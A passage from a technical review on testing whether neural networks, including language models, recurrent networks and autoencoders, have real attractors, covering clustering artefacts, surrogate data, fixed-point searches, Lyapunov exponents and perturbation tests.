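*Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) measured the distortion by running UMAP on data about 100 cities with 54 combinations of settings and random seeds. Clusters found in the two-dimensional results agreed only moderately with those in the original data. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.34 to 0.61.

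*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) points out that a score based only on the projection can't distinguish a real cluster from an artefact. If UMAP has widened a gap between groups of points, for example, the silhouette score on the reduced data will be higher even though the groups are no further apart in the original data.

### Clustering algorithms and the number of groups

Like spectral clustering, k-means always returns the requested number of groups, and the result can score well even if the data has no distinct groups. For example, k-means with five clusters would cut evenly spaced points on a line into five equal segments. These segments account for 96% of the variance and have an average silhouette score of about 0.56. The silhouette score would stay between 0.54 and 0.63 for any number of clusters from two to ten. Distinct groups usually produce a clear peak, so a score that hardly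 changes with the number of clusters is a warning sign that the groups may not be real.

Gaussian mixture models add components to fit any shape that isn't Gaussian, even if it is a single continuous group. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common way to choose the number of components, balances the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, against a penalty for each extra parameter. For 1,000 points spread evenly along a line, using two Gaussians instead of one improves the log-likelihood by about 70, while the penalty rises by only about 10, so BIC favours two components.

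With 100 points, both the improvement and the penalty are about 7, so the choice is nearly a tie. The improvement grows in proportion to the sample size, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. With more data, BIC will therefore favor more and more components, which describe the same line more accurately. If the preferred number of components rises steadily with the sample size, they probably describe a shape and not separate groups.

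In Marchetti's analysis, a two-component mixture fitted the distances between the teeth, with weights of 0.53 and 0.46. But Marchetti's proposed model was a single ring, on which many pairs of points are either close together or nearly opposite. The two peaks in the distances therefore don't imply two groups of teeth.

### Clusters that come from the prompts

Hidden states often reflect the wording of a prompt more than the property under study. Suppose each state is the sum of a template vector with squared length 9 and a topic vector with squared length 1, and that all the template and topic vectors are perpendicular to each other. The states of two prompts are then about 1.4 apart if the prompts share only a template, and about 4.2 apart if they share only a topic. Clustering would group the prompts by template, even if the researcher wanted to compare topics.

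Prompts that share an opening create even tighter clusters. In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If 1,000 prompts begin with the same 20 tokens, each of these positions produces 1,000 states that are identical at every layer, apart from rounding errors. A sample of all positions would therefore contain 20 near-perfect clusters, one for each shared position. Repeated tokens later in the text have a similar but weaker effect, because the words before them differ.

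One can check for these effects by comparing the clusters with the prompts' topics, templates and token positions. If they match closely, the inputs are a likely explanation, especially if the same groups already appear in the input embeddings. Attractors are still possible, since different topics could also lead to different basins. The researcher then has to vary topic and wording separately.

### Five "attractors" in DeepSeek V3

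An informal experiment with the language model DeepSeek V3 shows how several of these problems can combine. To map the model's attractor states, the experimenter took the 1,000 longest conversations from a public dataset, hoping that long conversations would lead to unusual states. DeepSeek V3 received each conversation, followed by a prompt telling it to feel deeply into whichever part of itself was most alive. The experimenter used an OpenAI model to turn the answers into text embeddings, reduced these to 50 dimensions with UMAP, and looked for clusters.

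DBSCAN, the silhouette score, BIC for Gaussian mixtures and the Davies–Bouldin index all gave five clusters, which the experimenter tentatively interpreted as attractors. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four methods used the same UMAP output. If UMAP had split a continuous range of answers into five separate groups, all four could have counted those groups correctly. Using 50 dimensions instead of two gives UMAP more room to arrange the points, but it still relies on the same graph of neighbours.

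The conversations may explain at least some of the clusters. About a fifth of them were close to pornographic, and the experimenter linked these to a cluster of "sensual / embodied" answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such cluster, which the experimenter suggested might reflect DeepSeek V3's weaker guardrails. That could be true, but the models can differ in how they respond to sexual content without having an attractor.

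The experimenter also trained a classifier to predict the cluster from an embedding of the conversation. Its average kappa score over 20 random splits of the data was 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One would expect this if the answers simply reflected the topic, but also if the model had five basins, since the starting point would then determine the destination. The score therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

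One reader objected that the final prompt had a large effect on the results and suggested repeating the experiment with very different questions, such as asking the model to describe its current processing state. If the clusters disappeared, that would suggest they depended on the combination of the conversation and a request for feelings. Another reader objected that the answers should be compared with those that followed ordinary text and conversations. The experimenter replied that the sample was meant to be ordinary but probably wasn't representative, and had already acknowledged that the five clusters didn't cover all possible attractor states.

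Several controls would help answer these objections. The experimenter could match the topics across conversations, change the final question, and cluster the original embeddings without UMAP. Running the analysis on artificial data with the same variances but no groups would show how often it finds five clusters anyway. Repeating the same conversation several times would show how much of the variation comes from random sampling.

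Even if the clusters survived all of this, the experiment would still not show movement, because it recorded only one answer per conversation. To look for attraction, the experimenter could continue the conversations for many turns, change the subject, and repeat the question at intervals. Answers that only reflected the topic should change with it. If there were attractors, answers that started outside the five groups should move into them and return to them after a small disturbance.

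## Which tests can show that an attractor is real?

Tests on recorded states can rule out artefacts of sampling and analysis, but only running the network from new states can show that those states converge to a candidate attractor. The tests on recordings take fewer resources, so it makes sense to run them first and drop the candidates that fail.

### Null models

One can repeat the analysis on surrogates, artificial datasets that match the recording in some respects and are otherwise random. Shuffling the states in time only tests whether successive states are related, and they almost always are. Schreiber and Schmitz's *Surrogate time series* describes surrogates that keep the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly a signal resembles itself at a later time. To make them, a Fourier transform splits the recording into waves, each wave gets a random shift, and the inverse transform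 turns the waves back into a signal. Applying the same random shifts to every coordinate also preserves the correlations between coordinates.

A test at the 5% level needs 19 surrogates. The researcher computes a statistic, such as the eigengap, for the recording and for each surrogate. If the recording has no structure beyond what the surrogates preserve, it has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the largest value. A test that also counts unusually small values needs 39 surrogates. Schreiber and Schmitz warn that the test is invalid if the researcher chose the statistic by looking at the same data.

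One illustration of the surrogate-data method uses a signal made by cubing the output of x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + noise. The signal is full of sudden bursts, which could be mistaken for a sign of complicated dynamics. Surrogates with the same autocorrelation and distribution of values had similar bursts.

That rule has a point attractor at 0 when the noise is off, and its surrogates show the same pull toward 0. A recording can therefore still have a simple point attractor even if it doesn't differ from its surrogates. If it does differ, the test only shows that a linear process with noise can't explain the recording.

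The Fourier method also treats the end of a recording as if it joined the beginning. If the two differ, the jump adds rapid fluctuations to the surrogates, and the recording can then differ from them only because it lacks these fluctuations. Schreiber and Schmitz removed this artefact from a 1,500-step example by using a 1,350-step stretch whose ends matched. A path that converges on an attractor usually ends far from where it began, so these surrogates are only suitable for the part of the recording after the path has settled.

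Neuroscientists compare recordings made under several conditions with surrogate data that have the same means and correlations across time, neurons and conditions. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses such surrogates to check whether rotating patterns of activity are surprising, given how smooth the data is. In a transformer, one could match correlations across layers, coordinates and prompts. But a negative result from a few coordinates is weak evidence. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotations lost their significance when the analysis used only as many neurons as there were muscle signals.

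**Untrained networks.** A network with the same architecture and random weights shows which results don't depend on training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched language models for individual coordinates with a readable meaning. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the score was 0.80 with trained weights and 0.61 with random ones, where 0.5 is chance. The random model had no readable coordinates, but it kept some large-scale structure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that randomised models scored much closer to trained ones than to a random control, so a high score on those metrics is weak evidence about what a model has learned.

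If an untrained network gives the same result, training didn't cause it, but the attractor may still be real. *KPFlow* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks with small weights collapsed to fixed points and networks with large weights became chaotic.

**Repeated runs.** Clusters should differ from each other more than runs of the same prompt with different random samples do. Even without sampling, rounding can make two runs differ. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) measured this rounding effect in a loop where each new input is the average of the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stays fixed, so the loop repeats one deterministic map. It settles into repeating text or becomes chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a steering vector added to the residual stream.

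Jones ran each loop in Qwen2.5-0.5B twice, changing only how the computer grouped the loops into batches, which affects rounding. In high-precision arithmetic, the two runs produced different text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The periodic loops mostly erased the rounding differences, as one would expect near an attractor. In bfloat16, a low-precision format common in language models, almost all the loops, including the periodic ones, diverged within two steps. A failure to return to the same state may therefore come from the arithmetic.

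### Robustness and held-out data

Real groups should still appear after reasonable changes to the distance measure, the number of neighbours and the set of prompts. They should also appear in neighbouring layers, unless there is a reason for them to form suddenly. Increasing the number of clusters should split existing groups without moving the boundaries between them.

A stricter test is to find the cluster centres in half the data and assign each state in the other half to the nearest centre. Clustering the second half independently should give nearly the same groups. The split has to keep whole prompts and trajectories together, because successive states are often almost identical and would make the halves agree if divided between them. *Detecting Metastable Basins in High Dimensions via Marginal Trajectory Distribution Discrimination* (Jones-McCormick, 2026) found that this similarity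 can lead a density-based algorithm to treat each trajectory as its own cluster.

This test rules out arbitrary divisions. If states cover a ring evenly and an algorithm cuts it in two, the cuts in the two halves of the data will have unrelated angles, so the groups will agree on only 75% of the states on average, even with the best matching of labels. But if states cover a line evenly, the algorithm will cut it near the middle in both halves of the data, so the groups will agree almost perfectly even though the line has no separate clusters. The non-attracting twin of the two-well map also passes, because its clusters are real.

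### Convergence from widely spread starts

Testing for attraction requires starting the network from states outside the clusters, including states between them. In *Data-Driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning*, Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues (2025) chose starting points by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each coordinate into as many intervals as there are points and puts one point in each interval. They ran the system from all the points and clustered only the final states.

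Gameiro and colleagues needed to know when the states had settled, but states on a cycle never stop moving. They measured the Hausdorff distance between the whole set of states at one time and at the next, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. This distance becomes small once the set stops changing, provided there are enough points to cover each cycle. In a system with circular attractors of radius 1 and 3, it levelled off after about six units of time, and clustering the final states then recovered both circles. They warn that a sample that is too small can give the wrong attractors.

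The Hausdorff distance is not enough by itself, because it is zero from the start in the non-attracting twin, where nothing moves. One also has to check that the final states fill much less of the space than the starting states did.

These distances need to be measured in the full space, since two states can overlap in a PCA plot while being far apart in the discarded directions. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) found that a network's activity was mostly low-dimensional but occasionally used extra dimensions to switch between stable states. PCA could easily remove those dimensions because they explain little of the variance.

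Finding all the attractors also takes several starting states. Jones examined 49,152 combinations of temperature and steering strength using different starting states, and found two families of repeating text at 9,675 of those combinations. With a single starting state, Jones would have found only one family at each of these settings.

Sampling can't establish that every state in a region converges. A proof requires an attracting neighbourhood, which is a closed and bounded region such that all states starting in it lie strictly inside it from some time onwards. For example, the two-well map sends the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 into the interval from 0.54 to 1.31 in one step, so there must be an attractor inside. A small enough change to the map wouldn't affect this conclusion. In the twin, every interval maps exactly onto itself, so none is an attracting neighbourhood.

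Researchers can prove that an attractor exists in a real network, at least locally. Jones used interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed bounds on every calculation, to prove that a period-8 loop in Qwen2.5-0.5B exists and attracts nearby states. The proof covers the full transformer map, but only for one orbit at one setting.

### Fixed points and their eigenvalues

Running a network usually leads to its stable fixed points, but it almost never leads to saddles, which attract states in some directions and repel them in others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find both kinds by minimising

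q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

where F(x) is the velocity of the state. For a rule f that works in steps, F(x) = f(x) − x. The function q is zero only at fixed points. It can have many minima, so the search starts from many states, usually taken from the network's normal trajectories.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could switch. Searches from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible memory. Of the others, 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and two had four unstable directions. When Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other memory. This is strong evidence that the saddle separates the two basins.

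The search can also stop at a slow point, where q has a minimum above zero. Two fixed points sometimes merge and vanish when a parameter changes, leaving a slow point that Sussillo and Barak call a ghost. States slow down as they pass it, so a short recording could make it look like an attractor. The threshold for accepting a fixed point therefore matters. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepted a point only if the squared distance moved in one step was below 10⁻¹⁰. At that speed, a state would move at most 0.01 in 1,000 steps. The paper also groups nearby solutions to avoid counting the same fixed point twice.

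Another approach keeps a fixed number of the slowest points. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) optimises 1,000 states from each memory period, keeps the slowest 100 and computes the largest eigenvalue at each. This always gives 100 points, however fast they move, so their speeds matter as much as their eigenvalues.

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian show whether a fixed point is stable. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, a system behaves like its linear approximation near a hyperbolic fixed point, as *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains. In a system that updates in discrete steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover points on an exact continuous attractor, or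 any point in the non-attracting twin.

Eigenvalues below 1 only guarantee that very small displacements eventually die out. For example, suppose a rule sends (x, y) to (0.8x + 10y, 0.8y). Both eigenvalues are 0.8, but a push of 0.01 in y produces a displacement of about 0.2 in x four steps later. In a nonlinear network, a displacement that large could carry the state out of the basin.

The input has to stay constant during the search for fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained another network to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. For each of the 51 inputs, they found a fixed point inside the oscillation, and these points didn't exist without the input. Each point had two unstable directions, so none was an attractor, but the cycles around them were.

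### Lyapunov exponents

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby trajectories separate or converge, so it can test for cycles and chaos as well as fixed points. If two states are a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is about

d₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the largest exponent. To estimate it, one runs two copies of the system from slightly different states and records how much the distance grows or shrinks at each step. After every step, one moves the second copy back to the original distance from the first, and finally averages the logarithms of the growth factors.

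If the largest exponent is negative, small disturbances die out. If it is positive and the states stay in a bounded region, the system is probably chaotic. In continuous time, a limit cycle has one exponent of zero, because a displacement along the cycle persists. In discrete time, a loop whose states never repeat exactly also has an exponent of zero. A stable cycle that repeats after a whole number of steps normally has only negative exponents. For example, Jones's loop with period 8 shrinks a displacement to 1.1% of its size on each circuit. Its exponent is therefore ln(0.011)/8, or about −0.56 per step.

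An exponent of zero is weak evidence of attraction, since the non-attracting twin has the same value. Jaca and colleagues cite work by Tomihari and colleagues in which normalisation pushed transformers towards a largest exponent near zero, which would mean that disturbances neither grow nor shrink much on average.

A short run can give a Lyapunov exponent with the wrong sign. In the two-well map, a state that starts at 0.1 has an average exponent of 0.09 over the first ten steps, although its long-run exponent is −0.22. A short run can also give a negative exponent for a trajectory that contracts before it reaches a chaotic region. Jones extended 192 runs labelled chaotic from each of two scans to 100,000 steps, and found that 16 were periodic in one scan and 49 in the other. Some took as long as 97,500 steps to settle.

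**Rounding.** Jones proposes a simple model of how rounding can imitate chaos. If each trajectory has relative noise σ and the copies start a relative distance ε apart, the measured exponent is about

max(λ, ln(√2 σ/ε))

With noise of 10⁻⁷ and an offset of 10⁻⁸, the second term is 2.65, so even a stable system would look chaotic. With an offset of 10⁻⁶, the term falls to −1.96 and no longer makes an exponent of −0.22 look positive. Repeating the estimate with several offsets can reveal the problem, because a real exponent doesn't depend on the offset. Jones found that such noise accounted for falsely positive exponents in early runs of models with about 70 billion parameters.

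Averaging the greatest possible stretching at each step does not give the Lyapunov exponent, because the direction stretched most in one step is usually not the direction stretched most in the next. In one of Jones's scans, this average had a median of 2.98 per step in chaotic loops and 2.57 in periodic ones, while the median exponent of the chaotic loops was 0.30. Multiplying the Jacobians over several consecutive steps before measuring the stretching reduces the error.

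### Pushing states and watching for return

Exponents and Jacobians describe how a network responds to very small disturbances. To find how large a disturbance the attractor can correct, one has to displace the state by different amounts and let the network run. Ceni and colleagues call the smallest disturbance that moves a network from one stable state to another its excitability threshold, and use it to measure how well a trained memory withstands noise.

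The threshold depends on the direction of the push. In the two-well map, a state at 1 returns after a push of less than 1 to the left or less than about 2.3 to the right. In high dimensions, random pushes can make a basin seem much wider than it is. A random push in 4,096 dimensions typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so if the nearest boundary were at a distance of 1, the push would need a length of about 64 to move the state that far towards it. Pushes towards other clusters are therefore important too.

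Steering a model along random directions helps test whether an effect depends on the direction chosen. Jones steered Qwen2.5-0.5B along the difference between its activations on philosophical and neutral sentences, and 6.8% of the settings in one scan were chaotic. With three random vectors of the same length, 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% were chaotic, so the first result is not evidence that the philosophical direction in particular made the loop chaotic.

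A negative exponent doesn't guarantee a wide basin. When Jones displaced the periodic loops by relative distances of 10⁻⁹ or more, over 10% of them separated from the undisturbed run. Jones suggests they crossed into other basins but didn't identify where they ended up.

The undisturbed copy should receive the same inputs and random samples as the disturbed one. Holding the input constant makes the test more convincing, because a changing input can also erase a disturbance. On a cycle, the disturbed state may return to a different phase, so the test should measure its distance to the nearest point on the cycle. For a suspected line or ring, pushes along it and across it need separate tests, as in the hypothalamus experiment.

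### Telling two starting states apart

Jones-McCormick's test uses a classifier to check whether two starting states share a basin in a system with random noise. One runs the system many times from each state, records its state after t* steps, and trains the classifier, a neural network, to tell which starting state each result came from. If the classifier does little better than chance on new runs, the two starting states probably share a basin.

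The test depends on two time scales. States in the same basin have to mix within t* steps, so that their distributions become nearly the same whatever the starting point. Exits from the basin have to remain rare over a longer time T. Let δ be the largest probability of leaving within T, and let ε be the largest remaining difference between the distribution at t* and the basin's common distribution, given that the state hasn't left. Jones-McCormick proves that the best possible classifier has an error rate of

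- at least (1 − δ)(½ − ε) if the states share a basin
- at most δ if they don't.

With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, these limits are 44% and 2%. The theorem only covers starting states well inside a basin, since one near the boundary could end up on either side of it. In practice the classifier also has to be good, because a poor one would merge distinct basins.

The full method starts with many candidate states and merges the pairs that the classifier can't distinguish. Jones-McCormick tried it on a system with two ring-shaped basins, one inside the other. In two dimensions, both this method and HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, recovered the basins perfectly. When Jones-McCormick embedded the rings in 100 noisy dimensions, HDBSCAN's adjusted Rand index fell to 0.01, while the classifier's stayed at 1. The classifier can learn to ignore the irrelevant directions, which all contribute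 to the Euclidean distances that HDBSCAN uses.

The method can't find basins that none of the candidates reach. In a system with 42 basins, it found 37 on average, while HDBSCAN found nearly all 42 because it used trajectories from more starting points.

It also failed when the time scales weren't well separated. Jones-McCormick applied it to alanine dipeptide, the small molecule in Herwig and colleagues' test, starting from 20 candidate states. The method found two basins when it used only two angles that describe the molecule's slow changes, but 16 when it used all 66 coordinates, because the runs were so short that the other coordinates still depended on their starting values. Hidden states that retain information about the prompt would cause the same problem, and every prompt could then appear to have its own basin.

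### The two-well map and its twin

The two maps give the same results until the tests use states outside the clusters:

| Test | Two-well map | Non-attracting twin |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters compared with surrogates and held-out data | Two reproducible clusters | The same two clusters |
| New starts spread evenly from −2 to 2, after 40 steps | About 95% within 0.015 of −1 or 1 | Still spread evenly |
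| Fixed points found | −1, 0 and 1 | Every starting state |
| Derivative at the fixed points | 0.8, 1.1 and 0.8 | 1 |
| Long-run Lyapunov exponent | −0.22 | 0 |
| Push from 1 to 0.7, after 10 steps | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| Push from 1 to −0.5, after 40 steps | −1.00 | −0.5 |

Minimising q leads to 0 from any starting state between about −0.58 and 0.58, although 0 repels states under the map, so the search can't identify attractors without the derivative. In the twin, ten times as many searches would find ten times as many "fixed points". A count that grows with the number of searches is a useful warning sign in real networks, where a long list of fixed points might mean only that the states hardly move.

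The classifier test needs noise, so suppose both maps add a random kick with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every step. In the two-well map, starting states at 0.8 and 1.2 are practically indistinguishable after 100 steps, while −1 and 1 remain easy to tell apart. In the twin, the best classifier's error after 100 steps is 34% for 0.8 and 1.2, but only 2% for −1 and 1. If two states count as sharing a basin when the error is above 25%, these four states would give two basins in both maps.

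A longer test distinguishes the two maps. After 10,000 steps, the error for −1 and 1 is still almost zero in the two-well map, but it has risen to 42% in the twin because the states keep wandering further. If the basins are real, the result should be stable over a wide range of times between how long states take to mix within a basin and how long they take to escape it.

### A neural cellular automaton

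*Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* applies several of these tests to networks that draw a picture of a green gecko. The picture has 40 × 40 cells with 16 numbers each, so the state has 25,600 dimensions. At every step, each cell updates its numbers using the same small network and its neighbours' states. Such networks often update only a random selection of cells at each step, but updating all of them made the dynamics deterministic. The three trained versions differed only in their random seed.

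The hidden state of these networks can keep moving after the picture stops changing, although researchers often assume that a still picture means a fixed point. In this study, the picture looked finished after 60 steps, but the hidden state of the first version took about 1,000 steps to settle into a loop only about 0.016 across. The study therefore discarded at least the first 2,000 steps before computing exponents and frequencies.

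The settled states were low-dimensional compared with the full 25,600 dimensions. In the three versions, 2, 12 and 17 principal components accounted for 95% of the variance. After standardising every coordinate, the second and third versions needed 35 and 33, so the exact number depends on the scaling.

The largest Lyapunov exponents were 0.0, −0.005 and −0.009, so there was no sign of chaos. The first version also had one dominant frequency, which fits a closed loop. The negative exponents of the other two could mean that the oscillations were slowly dying out, or that the true exponents were zero and the estimates slightly off.

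To check for slow decay, the study ran the second and third versions for 60,000 steps and repeatedly measured how far the states spread around their centre. The spread showed no downward trend, which is good evidence against it. After removing multiples and combinations of other frequencies, the study found four basic frequencies in the second version and three in the third. It concluded that both were quasi-periodic, meaning they combine several rhythms and never exactly repeat. This is plausible but less certain, because a very long repeating cycle could also have negative exponents and a steady spread.

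The study then disturbed the first and third versions. After small random disturbances, all five trials shown for each version returned to the original attractor. Large disturbances erased circular parts of the picture. The networks always redrew it, but some of the hidden states settled elsewhere, so the picture alone could not show whether a network had returned to its original attractor. In the first version, one hidden state ended up on a second loop whose centre was 0.6 from the original's, compared with 0.0009 for a trial that returned. In the third version, the corresponding distances were 1.7 and 0.004.

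The study suggests that the new states may be separate attractors, though they could also be long transients. The disturbed networks ran for 1,500 steps, fewer than the 2,000 to 4,000 steps the original states had to settle. Longer runs and a second set of small pushes, starting from the new states, could show which explanation is right.

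## Do recurrent networks, autoencoders and looped language models have attractors?

Many of them do, and researchers can check this more directly than in other networks. All three can repeatedly apply one fixed rule to their own state, so researchers can run the rule until the state settles, then perturb the state and see whether it returns. It is harder to tell whether such an attractor represents a memory, a pattern learned in training, or just the answer to the current input.

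### A line that holds a running count

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, using four architectures and three datasets. The networks process a review one token at a time, and a readout of the hidden state predicts the sentiment. The main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, trained on Yelp reviews.

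Two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in the trained network's hidden states. In an untrained network reading the same reviews, the variance was spread over many more. To test for attraction, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero and started the network from randomly chosen states it had visited while reading. The state always nearly stopped changing within a few steps. A fixed-point search then found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that pointed in the same direction as the readout.

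A search from more starting states would find more points on the same line, so 500 is not the number of attractors. At each fixed point, nearly all the Jacobian's eigenvalues were clearly below 1 in absolute value, but the eigenvalue of the slowest-decaying pattern was close to 1. The implied time scale was roughly 1,000 tokens for that pattern and 100 for each of the next two. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, the slowest pattern decays to 84% of its initial size and the next two decay to 17%.

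The eigenvectors show what the network remembers. Near a fixed point, a word that comes k tokens before the end changes the final state by about

λᵏ (ℓ·b) r

where λ is the eigenvalue of the slowest pattern and b is the word's immediate push on the hidden state. The left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of that push the slow pattern picks up, and the right eigenvector r is the direction in which the network stores it. Positive and negative words gave values of ℓ·b with opposite signs, neutral words gave values near zero, and r pointed along the line. In effect, the network counts positive and negative words by moving its state back and forth.

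Counting words explains most of the networks' performance. On Yelp, a simple classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% accuracy, while the best network reached 95.8%. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier did slightly better than all four networks.

Word order matters in phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" applied to the next four. The trained network again had a line of slow points, each with one eigenvalue near 1. Near the states it reached after either modifier, it also had patterns that decayed faster, which the paper links to the modifiers' short-lived effects. The computation can therefore depend on information that the attractor doesn't store.

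The line is probably a slow manifold rather than an exact continuous attractor. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted a point as fixed if the mean squared change per unit was below 10⁻⁸, which allows a typical change of up to 10⁻⁴ per step. Even if this drift were always in the same direction, it would add up to less than 0.02 per unit over a Yelp review, but a much longer text could reveal it. The simplest recurrent network trained on Yelp was an exception to the general pattern because it had an unstable oscillation.

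Spectral clustering could easily mislead here. The final states for strongly positive and strongly negative reviews lie towards opposite ends of the line, so clustering them might well return two groups. The network doesn't have two competing attractors, though, because a state in the middle of the line stays there while the words are neutral.

According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors of a network that sorts text into N classes form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

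### Clusters as the states of an automaton

For some tasks, a network only needs to keep track of which of a few states it is in. For example, to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, it needs two states, "even" and "odd". A machine with a finite set of states is called a finite automaton, and the sets of strings that such machines recognise are called regular languages. Many methods for explaining recurrent networks assume that hidden states form clusters that correspond to the states of an automaton.

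Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this assumption on 59 regular languages with known automata. They analysed 1,350 trained networks with at least 80% accuracy. For each cluster they computed an ambiguity score, the entropy of the automaton states in it. The score is 0 if all its members correspond to one automaton state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the automaton's states. If the automaton has two states, a cluster split 90 to 10 between them scores 0.47.

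K-means with eight times as many clusters as automaton states gave zero ambiguity in 58% of the networks. The average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst was 0.67. Logistic regression, which was given the correct labels, separated the automaton states perfectly in 91% of the networks. The hidden states therefore usually contain enough information to identify the automaton state, even where k-means fails to find the right groups.

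Mean-shift with a narrow bandwidth was perfect in 99% of the networks, but this means little because it sometimes produced 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states, and a cluster with one member always has an ambiguity of zero.

We should expect more clusters than automaton states. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand to imitate automata, and these form a separate cluster for each combination of automaton state and input symbol. A network imitating an automaton with 12 states and 6 symbols can therefore have 72 clusters. When a trained network's clusters were unambiguous, the automaton extracted from them had redundant states, and merging these gave the correct automaton.

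Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) extended the test to context-free languages in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, and the clusters became substantially less accurate. One such language consists of correctly nested brackets, where a reader has to remember how many brackets are open. No finite set of states is enough for every depth of nesting. A network might instead represent the depth as a position along a line, which a clustering algorithm would cut in arbitrary places. Muskardin and colleagues conclude that clustering is not a reliable way to simplify networks that process natural language.

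Clusters can also describe a network's states too finely. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) trained a linear decoder on the hidden states of recurrent networks, and the decoder identified small groups of automaton states instead of individual ones.

An automaton state can be a fixed point or part of a cycle, depending on the input. In the even–odd example, a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it, so a constant input of 0 gives two fixed points and a constant input of 1 gives a cycle of length two. The network's clusters attract nearby states if small errors shrink as the network reads. The results on long strings suggest that they do. The networks were trained on strings of up to 15 symbols, but in those that stayed accurate on 100 to 200 symbols, the ambiguity of the clusters stayed constant. A direct test would be to perturb a copy of the hidden state slightly, then run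 the network on the same string from both the original and the perturbed state.

### Why an autoencoder's loop can have attractors

An autoencoder's closed loop has no changing input. If one pass of the loop turns a code z into f(z), the arrow from z to f(z) shows where that code moves. Fumero and colleagues call the set of these arrows a latent vector field.

One argument that trained autoencoders have attractors starts from contraction. A map is a contraction if there is a constant C below 1 such that any two points end up at most C times as far apart as before. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point, and every starting point converges to it. A map with several attractors can't be a contraction everywhere, so for most trained autoencoders the argument has to apply locally, around each attractor. The two-well map, for example, contracts distances near −1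 and 1 but expands them near 0. Contraction is also stricter than the eigenvalue criterion for an attractor, because it rules out even temporary stretching.

Several features of training favour contraction. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which limits how much each layer can stretch a vector. Training on noisy or masked images teaches the network to map many versions of an image to the same output. Fumero and colleagues also measured 12 untrained image networks with random weights, and all of them reduced the variance of their inputs.

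Isolated attractors in an autoencoder depend on imperfect reconstruction, because accurate reconstruction limits contraction. If an autoencoder rebuilds an image perfectly, encoding the result gives the original code again, so that code is a fixed point. If it does this for a whole region of images, every code in that region is a fixed point and none attracts the others. Fumero and colleagues note that this happens in a linear autoencoder that has learned PCA, which behaves like the non-attracting twin of the two-well map.

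When ViT-MAE, a large pretrained image autoencoder, was run in a loop on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, the steps shrank exponentially. The Jacobian also gives a rough estimate of how long convergence takes. If the largest stretching factor at the attractor is 0.8, reducing a small distance a thousandfold takes about 31 passes. On a small autoencoder for handwritten digits, these estimates had a 0.67 correlation with the measured number of passes, and they were less accurate for codes that started far from the attractor.

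Fumero and colleagues also argue that each pass moves a code towards regions where the training data is denser. Their proof assumes the loop is a contraction on a single convex region containing all the fixed points. A contraction can have only one fixed point, so the proof doesn't cover autoencoders with several attractors, and for those the claim depends on experiments.

### Memorised examples and general patterns

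Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on three sets of small images to find out what the attractors contain. The autoencoders' codes had 2 to 512 numbers. They ran the loop from the training images, decoded the attractors and measured the cosine similarity between each decoded attractor and the closest training image. With codes of 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors closely resembled training images, and the autoencoders reconstructed new images poorly. With longer codes, the attractors became less like individual images and reconstruction improved. Training on fewer images also made the attractors more like the training data.

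They explain the connection by treating attractors as prototypes. For an image x with code z, let a be the nearest attractor and D the decoder. By the triangle inequality,

|x − D(z)| ≤ |x − D(a)| + |D(a) − D(z)|

The first term on the right is small if the prototype resembles the image. The second is small if the code lies close to an attractor and the decoder doesn't magnify the distance. Memorised examples make good prototypes for the training images but may leave new images far from any attractor. However, the inequality gives only an upper limit, and a PCA autoencoder can reconstruct its data well without any isolated attractors.

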